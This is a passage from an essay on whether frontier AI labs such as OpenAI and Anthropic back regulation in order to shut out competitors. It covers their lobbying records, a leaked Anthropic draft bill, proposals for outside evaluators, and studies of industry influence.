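Test design matters more under Anthropic's proposal, since an outside evaluator's verdict could keep a model off the market. Anthropic wants evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer and to publish their reviews. The government could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, illustrates the need for such precautions with the period before the financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and many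 risky mortgage investments got top grades.

A lenient evaluator endangers the public more than it endangers a competitor, who could hire the same one. A shortage of evaluators would be worse for challengers. Anthropic admits that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist yet, but wants evaluations to begin within six months of a law's enactment. If the biggest labs booked the few qualified evaluators first, a smaller covered developer might miss its evaluation, which would itself be a violation.

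### Amodei's reply to Baker

In August 2026, Amodei replied to the investor Gavin Baker on X and rejected the idea that AI must either be concentrated in a few hands through regulation or be distributed widely. He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He said that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost, and that the federal testing Anthropic wants would be more rigorous for frontier models than for models behind them. He also argued that AI concentrates power even without regulation, and that open weights only shift some of that power to whoever has the most chips.

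For companies well below the thresholds, he is basically right. They have no compliance costs while the leaders have some, which is the opposite of raising rivals' costs. "Completely" is a slight exaggeration, though. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that every frontier model developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic transparency report, which includes details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious safety incidents, but SB 53's fines apply only to large ones, so the burden on smaller ones is very light in practice.

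The reply is weaker about the future, because thresholds can change. California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, though the legislature would have to adopt them. The law itself says that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. When Newsom vetoed the earlier SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. Anthropic wants a government agency to review its proposed criteria at least once a year, and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

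Lawmakers have already tried to lower the threshold. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost as little as $5 million in computing. CSIS thinks this was probably a reaction to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with a reported cost of $6 million. New York dropped the provision, but a Michigan bill still contains a $5 million threshold, which applies only to developers that spend at least $100 million on models over a year. People can support lower thresholds without a selfish motive, because if a cheap model can do what an expensive one does, it is hard to explain why only the expensive one needs testing.

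The exemptions also don't help large companies that publish weights. Meta has far too much revenue to escape the state laws if it trains a big enough model, whether it sells the model or gives it away. It would mostly have to file paperwork under those laws, but a regime that can block releases could stop it from publishing the model. Amodei told Baker he was very supportive of a reported federal plan to test open models as they get closer to the frontier. At that point an open model begins to threaten Anthropic's business, but it is also when testing would matter most if Amodei is right about the danger.

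## Does the labs' conduct fit the motive alleged?

A lab that wants regulation to shut out competitors should support binding rules that burden its rivals more than itself. It should keep supporting them when a bill is close to passing, because the rules can only hold rivals back if they become law. A lab that mainly wants to be left alone may also call for regulation, but only in general terms, and it will prefer voluntary rules and object to every actual bill. A lab that is sincerely worried about AI should accept rules that cost it money, though it may still think a particular bill is bad. A lab can have more than one of these motives, and the labs have asked for different things in different years.

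### OpenAI's record

In 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the strictest category. It argued that GPT-3, its leading model at the time, was not a high-risk system. In May 2023, about a week after asking the Senate for licenses, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, then took this back within days. The two positions are compatible, since he wanted licenses for future models and the European rules would have covered products he was already selling. But OpenAI fought costly paperwork for every general-purpose model, even though it would have given the company decent protection against small developers.

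OpenAI also opposed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would endanger innovation. Google and Meta opposed it too. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts this campaign with the voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the government that August. A company that wanted regulation to shut out competitors had little reason to support SB 1047, because the bill spared small developers. The fight over the bill therefore doesn't prove that the labs don't want such regulation, though people often cite it as proof. It does show that OpenAI would not accept a law much like the one Altman had described to the Senate.

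OpenAI made the request that best fits the charge in March 2025, in proposals that also asked the Trump administration for protection from state rules. It called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-controlled and wanted the United States and its closest allies to ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. Such a ban would have removed some cheap competitors without burdening OpenAI, though the security worry may also have been real. In the rest of the document, OpenAI asked for less regulation. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, reported that 741 state AI bills were pending at the time, and that OpenAI wanted companies that joined its proposed voluntary federal scheme to get an easier path to government contracts.

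Two months later Altman testified before the Senate again. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that he hardly mentioned AI safety, which had come up dozens of times in his 2023 testimony. Half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the previous summer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then helped start a political fund, along with co-founders including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of the loudest critics of AI regulation. The fund pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies, according to Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. In 2026 OpenAI itself supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield labs from liability if their models cause critical harm.

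By June 2026, Altman was lobbying against the policy he had proposed three years earlier. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported that he was urging Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval before a model's release. He wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department, and more government scientists who understand cybersecurity and biological weapons. President Trump had just asked companies to hand over models voluntarily for up to 30 days of testing before release, and Altman wanted the testing to stay voluntary.

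The timing counts against the claim that Altman wanted licenses as a moat. In 2023 OpenAI was far ahead, and few open models could threaten it. By 2026 some commenters thought open-weight models were only months behind, so a license would have been worth much more to OpenAI, yet Altman asked Congress not to create one. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or about how much a license would hurt OpenAI itself. Asked about 2023 in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, he said he had expected Congress to pass a basic framework. He attributed the failure to the speed of the technology and the difficulty of getting Congress to do big things, and did not mention OpenAI's lobbying.

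Altman's position has since moved again, at least on paper. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares plans that he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published within five weeks of each other that summer. All three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single body able to restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Altman could say that restricting an occasional dangerous model is different from approving every model in advance. But given what OpenAI did in California, it might not support a bill that gave a regulator this power.

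### Anthropic's record

Anthropic has supported binding rules more often, though usually after asking for lighter ones. In 2024 it asked California's legislature to amend SB 1047 so that the state would have less power to act before any harm had happened. Amodei wrote in the company's response to the bill that the science of testing AI was so young that lawmakers should not act "too prescriptively, too early". After the legislature amended the bill, he told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. He stopped short of endorsing the bill, but his letter was more favorable than anything Newsom heard from OpenAI, Google or Meta.

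In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a few weeks before Newsom signed it. The law required little change from Anthropic, which was already publishing a safety framework, so the endorsement is weaker evidence of sincerity than support for a more demanding law would be. It could even have been a mild attempt to raise rivals' costs, but those rivals would have been other large companies, not startups.

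Anthropic asked for more in 2026. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, and compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration. On 12 September, he published an essay arguing that the industry must pace the development of frontier models. That weekend Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a possible pause, after several hacking incidents involving AI. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that markets around the world dipped the following Monday, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at an expected valuation of $2 trillion. The timing suggests that Anthropic cared about more than its share price.

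A pause could still help the leading labs by preserving their lead, an argument that Olson reports Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have made several times. The effect depends on who has to stop. If American labs paused while Chinese developers kept going, the leaders would lose ground to the open-weight models that already undercut them on price. If the government also restricted the use of Chinese models in the United States, the pause would protect the leaders instead. Olson thought such restrictions were a possible result, since few people expect China to join. Support for a pause is therefore weak evidence about motive until a lab says what it wants done about models from countries that don't pause.

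### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the company described the draft as representing the proposals in the framework it published in June. But where the framework had given lawmakers a choice, the draft tended to take the weaker option.

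Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the outside evaluator. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model on the market.

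The June framework had suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Under the draft, evaluators would instead register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and a lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim compared the draft with the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would require evaluators to have a license. Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, however, on company security and on the risks of automating AI research.

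The draft makes little sense as a plan for shutting out small competitors. Lenient audits would help a smaller lab as much as Anthropic, and a blocking power that the government could rarely use would threaten open-weight models less than the one in the June framework. The draft looks more like the kind of capture Hawley had warned about.

Hashim quotes another explanation from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than it is worried about the government being able to enforce them against everyone. The company had reason to be afraid, because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A company can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still not want to give an administration that has punished it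 the power to take its products off the market. But the draft would also have restricted every later administration.

The reaction to the leak also does not fit easily with the bootleggers-and-Baptists account. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. In October many of those advocates attacked Anthropic for asking for too little, and Calvin said the draft had made him "viscerally angry". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised within days to rewrite the language on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

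### What studies of industry influence found

Researchers who study AI lobbying worry more about weak rules than strict ones. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) draws on 17 anonymous interviews, held in January and February 2024, with policy experts from government, universities and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. Nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose models was invited. The interviewers asked what the industry wanted from policymakers, showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy, and asked which mattered most.

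Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, an argument some Hacker News commenters had made in 2023. The other thought the labs didn't need protection from competitors yet because they hadn't turned their products into a successful business, a reason that no longer applies. A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that it spends nothing more while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 could fit that description.

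The interviews show what well-informed people believed in early 2024, before most of the bills existed, but they can't establish what the companies intended. Wei and colleagues also warned against concluding that the industry had already captured AI policy, and most of their interviewees thought it had not. By their definition, capture requires both industry influence and a result that goes against the public interest, so lobbying for a good law doesn't count.

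Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They coded the articles by hand against a list of 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying and hiring former officials, and found 249 instances. The argument that most often accompanied these was that regulation stifles innovation. Commenters on Hacker News accuse the labs of the opposite tactic, frightening governments into regulating. The count depends on what journalists chose to report and which mechanisms were on the list, and Birhane and colleagues say it doesn't measure how much capture there is.

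Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, suggest how talk of safety could weaken regulation. They examine AI companies' public statements and technical practices using a framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who showed in 2003 how the designers of file-sharing software had used code to get around copyright law. They argue that when a company develops its own safety tests, it becomes the authority on what safety means. It can then tell lawmakers that the science is too young for binding rules and offer voluntary commitments instead. Amodei's letter about SB 1047 is one of their examples. They don't claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are lying.

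Yew and Judge interpret documents and don't measure how far any lawmaker was persuaded, but their argument describes OpenAI's March 2025 proposals well. It fits Anthropic's June 2026 framework less well, because Anthropic wanted mandatory evaluations despite the shortage of evaluators. The later leaked draft fits their argument better because it let evaluators vouch for themselves.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found little sign that companies can control what regulators know through formal comments alone. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, they used language models to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses offered less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and advocacy groups cited more research and law. But comments are the public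 part of lobbying, and a company with something to hide would more likely raise it in a private meeting.

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory moats in recent decades. His evidence is a footnote about Amazon, which grew by finding its way around existing antitrust law, and this is weak support for the claim. The claim also fits poorly with at least one case. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg asked Congress to make online platforms' legal immunity depend on having systems to find and remove unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems, and a startup might not. Ball makes the claim while arguing against a central AI regulator, which he opposes partly because he expects regulated firms to shape its rules. He worries even more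 that doctors, lawyers and other professions would lobby such a regulator to hold back AI that competes with them.

### Does self-interest discredit a warning?

The most prominent version of the charge came in October 2025 from Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Replying on X to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fear of AI, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. Amodei answered that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. This is true of startups that build products on Claude, but Anthropic would lose nothing if a startup that competes with it by training its own models failed.

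The case for distrust has grown stronger since then, because the labs now have more to protect. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. Olson adds that many of the organizations that might check the labs' claims employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the models for their research. Anthropic has suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator, and skeptics have responded by listing financial and personal ties between the two.

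All of this could be true even if everyone involved is sincere. The investor Gavin Baker, who has argued with Amodei about concentrated power, said that Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals would also be good for his business. This is probably the most defensible form of the charge, because people more easily believe things that suit them, and a sincere executive may never look hard for a remedy that would hurt the company.

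The accusers have interests too, as Wei and colleagues noted when they questioned the sincerity of some complaints about capture. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Marc Andreessen, whose firm holds a huge portfolio of AI companies, was paying what Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* calls a small army of lobbyists to oppose regulation. The same article counted about thirty lobbyists for Meta, which gave its models away and had much to lose from rules on open weights. Jensen Huang, who warned ministers at a G20 meeting in 2026 against fear-driven messages about AI, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to almost everyone who trains a model. If a financial stake were enough to dismiss Amodei, it would also be enough to dismiss them and nearly everyone else in the industry.

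A better test is whether the speaker would have said the same thing without the stake. Altman passes part of this test. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, so he can't have invented the fear to protect the company. He may still have found it useful later, since OpenAI attracted early staff and donors as the organization that would build AI safely.

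Altman's later statements fit the capture theory badly. As OpenAI grew richer, he talked about extinction less. In late 2023 he said he didn't think everyone was going to die, and in a September 2024 essay the only specific harm he named was disruption to the labor market. If he had been using fear to keep out competitors, he should have become more alarming as OpenAI had more to protect. But the change does suggest that his public statements follow his company's needs, which is a reason to discount his reassurances as well as his warnings.

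Some defenders of the labs point out that most leaders of the largest technology companies play the danger down. Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos called it overhyped. The defenders argue that these leaders would spread fear if it were good for their companies. This counters the claim that the whole industry invented the danger, but not the narrower charge that AI labs seek regulation to shut out competitors. Meta and Amazon made their money from other businesses and had less to gain than OpenAI or Anthropic from a license requirement for frontier models.

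The best reply to the charge of fear-mongering is that people with little to gain share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work made modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's most cited researchers, stayed in academia and has warned of extinction for years. They could be wrong, and other eminent researchers think they are, including Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he accused the labs of fear-mongering. But OpenAI's interest in shutting out competitors can't explain Hinton's and Bengio's views. People can also share the labs' fear without trusting the labs. In October 2026, Bengio advised people who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies.
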